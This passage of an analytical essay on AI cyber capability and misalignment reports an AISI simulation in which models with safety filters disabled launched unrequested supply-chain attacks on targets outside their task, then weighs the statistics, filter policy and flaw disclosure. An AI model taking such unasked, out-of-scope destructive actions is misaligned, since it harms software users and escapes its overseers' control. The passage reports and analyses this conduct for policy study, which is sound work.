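AISI's tests are relevant to misalignment. At the end of September, The Next Web reported that the institute had tested an early version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people depend on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside its assigned task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

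These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs and the exact instructions. If AISI ran each model equally often, the percentages could come from as few as 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. With so few runs, the difference between the models would be real, but the estimate of its size would be rough. A simulation also can't establish how often either model would attack a real company.

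The figures also count only completed attacks, so they combine how often a model tries with how often it succeeds. Suppose both models had attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs. Sol would then have succeeded in about 16 per cent of its attempts and Astra in about 73 per cent, and the whole increase would come from skill. Astra may instead have been more willing to go beyond its task, or both more willing and more skilled. In any of these cases, greater capability would have made an existing fault more harmful. Capability multiplies the harm that a bad user or a misaligned model can do, but it is not a danger on its own, contrary to what this section's argument sometimes implies.

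Under the June order, the NSA considers cyber skill but not misalignment. Agencies and professional defenders have good reasons to want models without the filters, which interfere with legitimate security work. They may therefore end up running the most skilful models with the fewest restraints. The filters were built mainly to stop misuse, but they might also catch some attacks that a model starts on its own.

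But AI that finds software flaws can also help people repair them, a benefit that nuclear weapons never offered. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organizations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. This is close to the policy Dunn Cavelty wanted. AI could also weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. If it raised the yearly chance that an outsider finds a given flaw from 5.7 to 30 per cent, outsiders would find about five in six within five years. If an agency kept a flaw secret, others would probably find it while the agency's own citizens were still exposed.

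However, finding flaws does not fix them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that power and water systems may run old software for years or decades because they cannot stop for repairs or because the software's maker has gone out of business. A model that finds flaws quickly may help attackers there before it helps defenders. Defenders still have good reason to use such a model, but in running it they accept whatever chance there is that it will attack something they never asked it to touch.
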